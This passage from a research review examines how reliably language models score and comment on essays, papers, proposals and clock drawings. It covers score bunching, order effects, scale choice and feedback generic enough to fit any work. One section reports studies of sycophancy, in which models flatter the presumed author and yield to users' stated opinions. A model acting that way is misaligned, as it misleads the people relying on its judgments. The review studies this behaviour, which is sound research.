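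Much of that 75.8% agreement could arise by chance, because most submissions are rejected. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. With 75.8% agreement and the same acceptance rate, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted, or about 12% of all submissions. A model that disagreed with one committee on about half of the papers that committee accepted would therefore do about as well as a second committee.

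### Narrow scores for published articles

In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025), Google's Gemini Pro scored 246 articles from three leading information systems journals on a scale of 1 to 10. The model saw only each article's introduction and conclusion. Its scores averaged 8.3, with a standard deviation of 0.50, and all fell between 6.0 and 9.6.

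Li and colleagues then asked how far apart two articles must be for the difference to show in such scores. Suppose the model squeezes the whole scale evenly into a range from L to H and scores in steps of 0.1. A difference in quality is sure to show if it is at least

0.9 / (H − L)

If the model uses three points of the scale, the difference must be at least 0.3 points. If it also gives only whole numbers, the difference must be at least 3 points.

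The paper concludes that model scoring is "prone to poor discrimination", but its formula gives only weak support for this. The true range of quality is unknown, so the paper tries several assumptions about it. The most demanding, a true average of 9 and a minimum of 5, requires a difference of only 0.17 points. The formula also ignores random error, and an error of half a point would disturb the ranking much more than the compression of scores does. The narrow range of scores doesn't prove compression either, because every article had already passed review at a leading journal.

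When Gemini compared articles in pairs, its choice often depended on which article came first. The researchers estimate from these inconsistencies that it chose wrongly 22% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of article. The estimate assumes that errors are random. If Gemini picked the worse article in both orders because of that article's style, for example, the method would usually count the choice as correct.

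### ChatGPT and Britain's research assessment

Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF) provides a much larger set of expert judgments. In 2021, panels of academics gave articles from all fields up to four stars. The scores of individual articles aren't public, so the information scientist Thelwall and other researchers have mostly compared ChatGPT's scores with the average REF score of the department that submitted the article.

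*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) reports a correlation of nearly 0.8 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. Correlations were at least moderate in the other health and life sciences except clinical medicine, and weakest but still positive in the arts and humanities.

These correlations could be too low, because an article can be much better or worse than its department's average, which makes the criterion noisy. They could also be too high. As with Landesberg's pooled correlations, a model could do well without being able to rank two articles from the same department, here by recognizing the topics and methods typical of strong departments.

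Thelwall argues in *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) that ChatGPT guesses a plausible score rather than evaluating the research. The main evidence is that its scores matched the criterion best when its input was only the title and abstract. A reviewer who was checking the methods should do better with the whole article.

Averaging several runs improves the results, probably because it breaks ties. If ChatGPT gives one article three stars in all five runs, and gives another three stars in three runs and four stars in two, the averages are 3.0 and 3.4. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), Thelwall suggests that the average reflects how certain the model is. The results in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) fit this explanation. Google's small Gemma model gave identical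 scores in all five runs for 95.7% of articles, and averaging raised its correlations by 2% at most. Gemini gave identical scores for 45% of articles and gained 8%.

As with essays, averaging several runs doesn't remove a preference that affects all of them. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) found that, in six health and life science fields, the complexity of an abstract's language was more closely related to ChatGPT's scores than to REF scores. These REF scores were departmental averages, and noise in them could explain some of the difference, but the same pattern appeared in 500 papers with individual REF scores.

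ChatGPT has also scored whole departments on their research environment, for which the panels' own scores are available. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) reports correlations with these mostly between 0.65 and 0.80. The relationship was not significant in classics and at most weak in clinical medicine.

### Conference papers and their reviewers

ICLR, another machine learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores for each paper. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (2024) used papers submitted in 2017 and averaged 30 ChatGPT scores for each. When ChatGPT was given the full text, its scores averaged 8.04, compared with 5.66 for the reviewers. More than half of the papers had an average ChatGPT score between 8 and 8.5.

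| Reviewers' average score | Papers | Share with a ChatGPT average above 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 38 | 26% |
| 4 | 40 | 50% |
| 5 | 40 | 60% |
| 6 | 39 | 79% |
| 7 | 40 | 73% |
| 8 | 47 | 91% |

ChatGPT's scores were lenient and bunched together but still informative. If papers the reviewers scored 7 or 8 count as strong and those they scored 4 or less count as weak, the AUC is about 0.75. This treats papers as tied if their ChatGPT averages fall in the same half-point band (or the wider band at the bottom). But an editor who rejected papers with a ChatGPT average of 7 or less would reject only seven of the 244.

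The AUC would be lower for ordinary submissions, because this comparison leaves out middling papers. ChatGPT may also have seen some of the papers or their public reviews in training. But adding the full text improved the correlation here, which is some evidence that the model doesn't only guess from the abstract.

### Faults planted in papers

A model can agree with reviewers without checking whether a paper's reasoning holds up. To test this directly, Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted faults in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. They used a language model to make three kinds of change:

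- It altered a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause.
- It added a result to a conclusion that the experiments didn't support.
- It weakened a result but left the conclusion alone. In one paper, a score of 0.907 in a table became 0.807.

They also made versions with only surface changes, such as British spelling, minor language errors or a different layout. If an automatic reviewer can detect faulty reasoning, its reviews should change more in response to the planted faults than to these surface changes. The researchers measured how many comments were about the soundness of the research, the share of positive remarks, and the overall score.

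None of the 12 automatic reviewers, which included general models such as GPT-4.1 and systems built for reviewing, reacted significantly more to the faults on any of the three measures. To check that the test worked, the researchers also simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the planted fault and lowered the score. The test easily detected its reactions.

That check is less demanding than it looks because the simulated reviewer paraphrased the same review each time, so its reviews varied little apart from the fault. Real automatic reviews changed a lot after surface edits, with only 27% to 57% overlap in what they asserted. A model that noticed some of the faults could therefore have failed to produce a significant difference.

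Some of the faults may also have been too minor to affect an overall judgment. Human checkers thought 90% of the edits made the paper less sound, but they often disagreed about individual edits, such as adding the word "significant" to a claim. The models are also old now, so the result doesn't show what current ones would miss.

Dycke and Gurevych contrast their finding with earlier work in which GPT-4o-mini found about 40% of errors in papers. They suggest that catching many of those errors took knowledge, such as recognizing a wrong formula, while catching the errors in their study required comparing different parts of the same paper. If they are right, a model that can correct a formula may still miss a conclusion the data don't support.

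### Predicting which ideas will work

For proposals, a later outcome can be a better criterion than reviewers' opinions. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to spend about 100 hours each carrying out one research idea. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Human experts scored the ideas beforehand, and other experts scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

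| | Expert ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score before | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Average overall score after | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Reviewers preferred the AI ideas before anyone had tried them, but not afterwards. The expert ideas scored higher in the end, though the difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. Within each group, the first score barely predicted the second. The samples are small and both sets of scores are noisy, so a moderate true correlation is still possible. But if reviewers' first scores predict later ones this poorly, a model could agree with reviewers' first impressions perfectly and still be poor at choosing projects.

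The reviewers' comments suggest why. Many assumed before the experiments that the method would work, but when they considered the actual results, they noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements.

Wen and colleagues gave language models pairs of methods from published AI papers and asked which method in each pair performed better on most of the paper's tests. In the pairs used for scoring, at least one method was newer than the model's training data. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 52% of the time, and 77% after training on 6,000 older pairs.

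As in JudgeBench, a choice counted only if the model made it in both orders, so 52% is well above random guessing. But a model with a consistent but irrelevant preference could have scored 50%.

On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system, which could also search for related papers, got 64% right, while a majority vote of five experts got 49%. The difference is only seven pairs, and each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair, so this is weak evidence that the system is better than an expert who studies a proposal carefully. The system was about as accurate when the older method won, which suggests it wasn't simply picking the newer method, a shortcut that would often work because authors usually publish methods that beat older ones.

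Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a similar benefit from training. Training on pairs from public rankings of AI methods raised a small model to 77% accuracy, while GPT-5 without this training scored 61%. An ordinary chatbot hasn't had this training either, so someone who pastes a proposal into one shouldn't expect 77% accuracy.

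Neuroscience is an exception. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), models without special training picked the original abstract over an altered version 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human experts. However, the test measured whether they could identify the real result, not whether they could judge if it was useful.

### Which proposals do researchers prefer?

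*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share experienced researchers' judgment of AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others only 53% of the time. When a researcher held a preference with strong confidence after discussion, people outside the discussion agreed 68% of the time. The final set of 92 pairs included only those where one researcher's scores also differed by at least two points, which brought the estimated human ceiling to 77%. This ceiling applies only to pairs where somebody saw a clear difference.

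The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The others scored within the range expected by chance. Fable 5's lead isn't strong evidence of skill, since the best of 19 judges who guessed once on each pair would be expected to score close to 60%. But its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, which makes luck less likely.

The models were sensitive to the order of the proposals, and they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The researchers' instructions, which the models also received, were not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the test covered only 18 pairs.

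### Does choosing good experiments make a good reviewer?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a related skill on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data. A model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model chooses what to try next. The model has 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the model is compared with the best of their attempts.

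Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match a result that took an expert 40 hours. The estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), partly because the ratio varied greatly between problems.

TasteVal shows that the model can find a good solution by trial and error when someone else has chosen the problem. A reviewer's task is harder because the reviewer has to judge a plan before anyone carries it out, while the model in TasteVal sees the result of each experiment and can drop a bad idea. A reviewer also has to decide whether the problem is worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test.

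The model also had a clear measure of progress, which many research proposals lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the earlier Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with only four problems, and the experts had been able to see the scoring method.

In another part of the study, which is closer to reviewing, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments proposed by other models or people. They read a description of each experiment and earlier results from the same project. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. Being able to partly predict how someone else's experiment will turn out is useful for judging a proposal, but it doesn't show whether the experiment is worth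 running, since one with a completely predictable result would teach the researchers nothing.

Claude Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best experts on those four TasteVal problems, but its choices between the TASTE proposals were no better than chance. It may be better at finding what works than at recognizing which questions matter. It's also possible that the researchers' preferences in TASTE are a poor guide to which proposals would succeed, as the first impressions were in Si and colleagues' study.

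## Why do model scores bunch together, and can better questions spread them out?

Language models often give works of very different quality nearly the same score. This happened on some of the essay sets in Sunkavalli's audit, and in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where a one-point difference in the human marks for an essay trait corresponded to a difference of only 0.29 to 0.44 points in the judges' scores. Multiplying the scores easily spreads them out. It is harder to recover differences in quality that the model detected but its scores don't reflect, and no method can recover differences the model never detected.

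### When does compression do harm?

Suppose a judge maps quality from 1 to 10 evenly onto scores from 7 to 9. Each extra point of quality adds 2/9 of a point to the score. If the judge reports every decimal, it still ranks the works perfectly.

The trouble starts when it rounds. The formula for Gemini's article scores applied to steps of 0.1. In general, if scores run from L to H, a difference in quality is sure to show only if it is at least

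rounding step × 9 / (H − L)

Suppose a model maps quality on a 1-to-10 scale linearly onto scores from 7 to 9, then rounds to whole numbers. Two works must differ in quality by at least 4.5 points to guarantee different scores. For example, works of quality 3.3 and 7.7 both get an 8. Rounding to half points lowers this minimum to 2.25 points, and rounding to tenths lowers it to 0.45. If quality is spread evenly from 1 to 10, 37.5% of all pairs tie under whole-number scores from 7 to 9, compared with about 10% under whole-number scores over the full scale.

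Compression can also make random error more harmful, depending on when the error enters. Suppose each score contains a random error of about half a point, however much of the scale the judge uses. If compression shrinks a three-point difference in quality between two works to 0.67 points, the judge ranks them correctly about 83% of the time. On the full scale, it would almost always rank them correctly. But if the error enters the judge's estimate of quality before compression, it shrinks along with the differences, and compression doesn't affect how often the judge ranks the works correctly.

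### The most likely score hides information

Before a model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. The user normally sees only one number, often the most likely one. Suppose a model gives one essay a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and another essay a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of a 6. If it prints the most likely score, both essays get a 7, but their probability-weighted averages are 7.45 and 6.55.

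Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether such averages rank answers better. Four models judged pairs of chatbot answers for which the preferred answer was known, and a tie counted as half correct. The table shows results for two of the judges on one collection of pairs. They scored each answer separately, on a scale from 1 to 9.

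| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy using the most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy using the average score | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Pairs tied on the most likely score | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the average on those tied pairs | 72% | 69% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the ties. For GPT-4o, 17% of the pairs were tied, and getting 72% of them right instead of 50% accounts for 3.7 points of the 4.0-point gain. The average therefore improves the ranking as well as spreading the scores. Across all models and ways of asking, the average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

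Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found a similar difference when they combined the scores of six small models. The combined scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.31 when the inputs were average scores and 0.26 when they were the most likely scores.

A chatbot user can't see the probabilities but can approximate the average by asking the same question in several separate conversations. This doesn't help if the model gives the same score every time, as Google's small Gemma model did for most research articles.

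Asking for an explanation before the score can remove some of the information in a model's score distribution. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation first, the standard deviation of its score distribution fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Once the model has written an argument for a 7, it puts almost all the probability on 7. Dropping the explanation raised accuracy using the average score from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama and from 87.4% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. Average scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

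This doesn't show that reasoning is harmful in general, because these explanations were short and the judges are now old. The code judges that reasoned at length before answering did much better than those that didn't. Averaging scores from several chains of reasoning might keep the benefit of both, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Ratings from internal signals

Girrbach and colleagues looked for better ratings inside the model. They compared the printed score from 1 to 10 with three alternatives:

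- the average score, weighted by the model's probabilities
- the probability of answering "yes" when asked if the response is good
- a probe trained on the model's internal activity

The table gives the average accuracy on ten collections of answer pairs. The researchers broke ties between printed scores at random.

| Judge | Printed score | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
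| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |

The weighted average ranked answers better than the printed score for three of the four judges, but much worse for Qwen3 14B, even though the probe shows that this model's internal activity contained useful information. Anyone who wants to use weighted averages should therefore first check them on a few pairs of known quality. Probes need labelled training pairs and access to the model's internals, so they are an option for developers but not for chatbot users.

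Spreading ratings out does not necessarily make them more accurate. Ratings based on the probability of "yes" mostly fell close to 0 or 1, but Llama's correlated less well with reference ratings (0.53) than its printed scores did (0.61).

Choosing the best of many answers is a harder test. Girrbach and colleagues had 22 models answer 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking of the answers with GPT-5-Mini's. Llama's rank correlation rose from 0.30 with printed scores to 0.45 with weighted averages. Some of that improvement may reflect preferences that Llama and GPT-5-Mini share.

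### Does training make models too agreeable?

Training on people's ratings may teach models to praise, which could explain why some scores bunch near the top. In a separate test by Girrbach and colleagues, two of the 12 judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to responses that GPT-4 had rejected in favor of another. The researchers suggest a simpler reason, that most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

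Agreeableness doesn't explain the whole pattern. All but one of the judges in Sunkavalli's audit gave the Portuguese essays lower marks on average than people did. Models also differ a lot. On research-level mathematics, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that two Qwen models gave most solutions close to 10 out of 10, while two of OpenAI's open models used much of the scale.

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) propose a different effect of training. People tend to avoid extreme ratings, and models trained on human preferences may learn to do the same. This would explain why a judge scores the best work too low as well as the worst work too high. This is only a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by having the same model score the same works before and after preference training.

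### Flattery of the author

A model may also flatter the person it takes to be the author. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *SWAY* (2026) traces controlled experiments on sycophancy to Sharma and colleagues (2023), who varied the prompt and measured how the answers changed.

Later studies found that a user's wording affects how sycophantic a model is. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models gave way to an opinion more often when the user stated it in the first person. *SWAY* describes 2026 experiments by Dubois and colleagues that found the same effect, and also found that models were less sycophantic when the user asked a question instead of making a statement. These experiments concern opinions, not marks for work, but they suggest asking "How good is this essay?" without mentioning who wrote it.

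Reducing flattery may lower the scores without improving the ranking. If flattery adds one point to every essay, it is only leniency and leaves their order unchanged. Below the top of the scale, flattery compresses scores only if weak essays gain more than strong ones. To test for this, one could present the same essays as the user's own and as a stranger's, then compare both the AUC and the average score.

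Flattery can also affect how much people revise. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised a piece of writing after getting feedback from an AI with one of four manners. Those with an objective AI added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with a mildly flattering one. The final drafts did not detectably differ in quality, so the extra revision may not have helped much.

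### Differences the judge can't see

Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that a model can distinguish works only by differences it knows enough to recognize. If two proofs differ only in a step the model doesn't understand, they look equally good to it. As the work improves, more of the remaining differences fall outside the model's knowledge, and the scores of the best works converge.

This is only an argument, but it can be tested. If missing knowledge caused most ties, the model's probabilities would contain nothing useful about the tied works, and the average score would order them correctly about half the time. In Wang and colleagues' test, it was right about 70% of the time, so missing knowledge can't explain all of those ties.

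Some indirect evidence suggests a limit. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models judged answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.89 for the 70B version and 0.93 for GPT-5.4. Larger models usually know more, but they also differ in other ways, and for Gemma 3 the AUC was almost the same for the smallest version (0.875) and the largest (0.879).

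Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models as judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by weak models. On competition mathematics, the judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers by stronger models. Training the same judges on the stronger models' answers improved their accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the drop, though it looks like Dietz's limit, came partly from the answers being unfamiliar.

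If a judge lacks the knowledge to grade the work, rewording the question won't help. The user has to supply that knowledge, for example with a reference answer, or find a better judge.

### Do finer scales help?

A scale with more points is an obvious remedy for ties. Girrbach and colleagues had their 12 judges score responses to 5,000 prompts on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. For each prompt, GPT-4 had preferred one of two responses. The averages below are calculated from each judge's published results.

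| | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response scores higher | 34% | 43% |
| Tie | 53% | 36% |
| Preferred response scores lower | 13% | 21% |
| Accuracy with ties as half | 60% | 61% |

The longer scale removed a third of the ties, but it added almost as many wrong orderings as right ones. Reporting only the first row would make this look like a big improvement. Accuracy rose from 71% to 75% for the best judge, Llama 70B, while the weakest judges stayed close to 50% on both scales. A finer scale seems to help only if the judge can make finer distinctions.

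Adding even more points to the scale can make the scores worse. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 1-to-9 scale with a 1-to-99 scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%.

Scores may bunch together partly because models favor certain numbers. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 answers on different scales. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the answers exactly 7.0. On a scale of 0 to 5, it gave 78.9% the maximum, although many of the answers were correct and deserved it.

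In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend a scale of 0 to 5. Six models and twelve graduate students rated 150 items from six tasks, and all could give fractional scores.

| Scale | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.85 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.81 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.84 |

The measure is an intraclass correlation that penalizes severity as well as poor ranking, so a higher value doesn't mean the models ranked the items better. The differences are also small, and on chatbot answers the 0-to-10 scale did best. Liu and colleagues tested five scales on 30 combinations of model and task, and each scale was best in at least one. Choosing a scale by testing it on a few human-rated works is therefore safer than relying on a general rule.

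### Telling the judge to use the whole scale

Rewording the instructions can move scores a lot without changing the ranking much. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two alternative prompts shifted the scores, but the rankings from different prompts correlated at more than 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated prompts on the clock drawing test, which helps screen for dementia. A patient draws a clock face, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognizable) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave GPT-5 the scoring rules and 597 drawings, about 100 at each score.

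| Prompt | Average error | Correct on true 0s | Correct on true 5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The researchers suspected that clinical language made the model cautious, so they removed the medical terms, but this made the scores worse. Giving it examples improved them, especially at the top of the scale. Some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, since a judge can only misjudge a 0 upwards and a 5 downwards. But GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34% of the drawings, compared with 26% for an image model trained on human scores.

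These figures measure accuracy at each level, not ranking, but GPT-5's errors suggest a problem beyond compression. Given only the scoring rules, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. A 5 from GPT-5 was therefore no evidence that a drawing deserved a 5 rather than a 4, and spreading out the scores wouldn't have changed that.

Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. On programming problems, this made scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale much more consistent with those on the 0-to-5 scale. The share of answers whose two scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 fell from 94% to 29%. The instruction corrected the level of the scores but created many ties, because about two-thirds of the answers now had the maximum score.

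A prompt can also limit ties, much as Harvard's cap limits A's. *You're Hired* (2026) describes a system for choosing among AI models in which all ten candidates first scored 9 or 9.5 out of 10. The developers changed the prompt to show the judge the answers side by side and told it not to give identical scores unless it could find no real difference. This is better than a strict quota because it allows real ties and requires a reason to separate the rest. But as with any forced ranking, more varied scores don't show that the new order is right.

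### Comparing works directly

Showing the judge two works at once avoids the scale. In Wang and colleagues' tests without written explanations, GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of pairs when it compared the answers directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately, using the probabilities in both cases. On a second collection, the figures were 85.9% and 83.2%. But direct comparison lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the first collection from 79.3% to 68.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a strong judge can benefit from seeing both answers.

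The order of the works affects the judge's choice, as it did for code and research proposals. Asking in both orders and treating a contradiction as a tie is safe, but it discards information about the judge's confidence. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that A is better when A comes first, and 60% sure that B is better when B comes first. The verdicts conflict, but the average probability that A is better is 65%, so the judge should choose A. When Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose between "better", "equal" and "worse", averaging the probabilities before choosing raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

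Direct comparisons can also conflict with a judge's scores or with one another. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines both kinds of conflict. A judge might score X above Y but choose Y when it sees them together, or it might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Li and colleagues cite a study in which leading judges had inconsistent preferences in roughly a quarter of difficult cases.

Comparing every pair also takes many model calls. A class of 30 essays has 435 pairs, or 870 comparisons if each pair is judged in both orders. GPT-4o could instead rank a whole list at once. On sets of six chatbot answers, it ordered 86.8% of pairs correctly this way, slightly more than with separate comparisons, but these rankings were the most sensitive to the order in which the answers appeared.

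When preferences form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them. The usual compromise is to rank works by how many comparisons each wins. This works well if a few cycles occur among many essays, but in a cycle of three drafts, each wins once, so they are tied again.

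## Do the written comments depend on the work, or would they fit any work?

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949), a psychologist gave 39 students a personality test. A week later, each student got the same typed sketch with their own name on it. Most of its statements came from an astrology book. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their character, from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.3, and only five students gave less than a 4.

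The students weren't exactly wrong, because statements like "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which 38 of them accepted, are true of nearly everyone. They could compare the sketch with themselves but not with anyone else's sketch. Similarly, an author who reads only the comments on their own work can't tell whether every other author got the same ones.

*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews dozens of later studies, most of which found the same effect. People also accepted flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. In *Gullibility and Psychometrics* (Hunt and Biggs, 2011), employees were less ready to accept false descriptions than the literature often suggests. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), people generally found made-up predictions about their behavior convincing, and rated those attributed to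 AI as more valid than those attributed to astrology.

Writers' satisfaction with comments is therefore weak evidence that the comments depend on the work. *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback* (2025) reports that students found a model's comments on their essays mostly useful and accurate. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 students, who didn't know the source, found a model's comments about as helpful as a teacher's. Forer's students would probably have said similar things about their sketches.

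A better survey question is whether the comments would fit someone else's work. In a 1977 study cited by Dickson and Kelly, students rated a generic profile as accurate, but not as a description of them as individuals. For *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), Liang, Zhang and colleagues asked 308 researchers about GPT-4's comments on their own papers. While 57% found the comments helpful or very helpful, only 31% thought they were at least as specific as peer reviewers' comments.

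Three tests of a language model's comments would show more than a survey would. All three are proposals, but researchers have tried something similar to each.

| Test | What people do | Closest thing tried |
|---|---|---|
| Reading back | Rank hidden works using only the comments | Doctors rating applicants from reference letters |
| Matching | Pair each comment with its work | Software comparing model and human reviews of papers |
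| Swap | Rate comments on their own work or on someone else's | Students judging real and false personality profiles |

### The reading-back test

In the reading-back test, a judge scores and comments on a set of works whose quality is known. Other people, who see only the comments, then estimate how good each work is. The AUC of their estimates measures how much the comments reveal about quality, and can be compared with the AUC of the judge's own scores.

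Suppose the scores have an AUC of 0.80 and the readers' estimates only 0.55. The scores separate stronger work from weaker work, but an author who reads only the comments won't learn much about which works are better. The reverse can also happen. A judge might give every essay a 7, but its comments might suggest that one student deal with an objection in the second paragraph, and point out that another student's essay has the alliances wrong and a conclusion that contradicts the introduction. The scores have an AUC of 0.5, yet most readers could tell from the comments which essay was better.

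Readers shouldn't see quotations from the works, because a clumsy sentence reveals poor writing even if the judge praised it. Running the test on comments by experts is also worthwhile. If readers can't rank the works from those either, the readers may be at fault.

Pianello, Abouezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Program Directors of Anesthesiology Residency Programs Interpret Narrative Letters of Recommendation*, did something similar with reference letters. One program director chose five of their own letters, each meant to convey a different strength of applicant. Ten other directors read the letters without names and rated the applicants as outstanding, excellent, very good, acceptable or problematic. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the writer's intended ratings, but only 48% matched exactly.

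The ratings were less accurate for the weaker letters. Readers chose the intended category in 13 of 19 ratings of the two strongest letters, but in only 9 of 27 ratings of the other three. Three of the nine directors who rated the "problematic" applicant thought the letter described a very good one. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen readers, each rating one of two neighboring letters, would put them in the right order. The calculation uses the published ratings and counts ties as half.

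| Letters | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| Outstanding and excellent | 77% |
| Excellent and very good | 51% |
| Very good and acceptable | 96% |
| Acceptable and problematic | 54% |

Readers could easily tell the top three letters from the bottom two, but not an acceptable applicant from a problematic one. Comments on essays may have the same weakness if a judge describes mediocre and very poor work in the same gentle terms. A student with a very poor draft would then not realize how much revision it needs.

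This was a small study of letters by one writer, who picked them because they differed in strength. Pianello and colleagues cite a 2021 study of orthopedic surgery letters that found low correlations between what writers meant and what readers understood. Both studies compared readers' interpretations with the writer's intention. A reading-back test of a model should instead compare them with the quality of the work, since a comment can convey a mistaken opinion clearly.

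### The matching test

In the matching test, readers decide which comment belongs to which of several works. Forer notes that psychologists had already used matching to check personality assessments. Trained clinicians' assessments did fairly well, while some methods of reading character from handwriting did not.

A reader who pairs four comments with four works at random gets 25% of the pairs right on average, and gets all four right one time in 24. The four answers aren't independent, because anyone who gets three right must also get the fourth. Giving each reader only one comment and four works avoids this dependence.

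Matching comments to works is too easy if the works are on different topics. Anyone can match "Your account of the alliances needs more evidence" with an essay on the First World War if the other three are about vaccines, football and school uniforms, even though the comment might fit every essay on the war. Researchers should therefore use works that all respond to the same task, and mask names, quotations and other identifying details in the comments.

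The masking procedure in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) would work here. It puts labels in place of quotations from the student, suggested rewrites and suggested additions. For example, a comment that corrects the spelling of "assitance" becomes "Check spelling: [quote] should be [rewrite]", which would fit any essay with a spelling mistake.

They used the procedure to compare 3,021 comments by 61 teachers on 448 school essays with comments by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Within each assignment, the models' comments were 27% to 50% more alike in meaning than the teachers' comments. After masking, the gap grew to between 48% and 59%, so quotations and suggested wording had made the models' comments look more varied than they were.

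Some of the variety in the teachers' comments may come from the teachers rather than the essays. Sixty-one people have different habits, just as reference letter writers do, while each model is a single writer. A model's comments can also vary for reasons unrelated to the essay. Asking GPT-5.2 for 20 possible comments instead of one set made the comments less alike, but the extra variety came from the instruction. Neither kind of variety raises the score on a matching test, because only differences that correspond to the works count.

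Liang and colleagues came closest to running such a test on a model's comments. They used software to extract the separate points in GPT-4's reviews of research papers and check how many of them a human reviewer of the same paper had also made. They then repeated the check after replacing each GPT-4 review with one of a different paper.

| Papers | GPT-4's review of the same paper | GPT-4's review of another paper |
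|---|---|---|
| *Nature* journals | 30.9% | 0.4% |
| ICLR conference | 39.2% | 3.9% |

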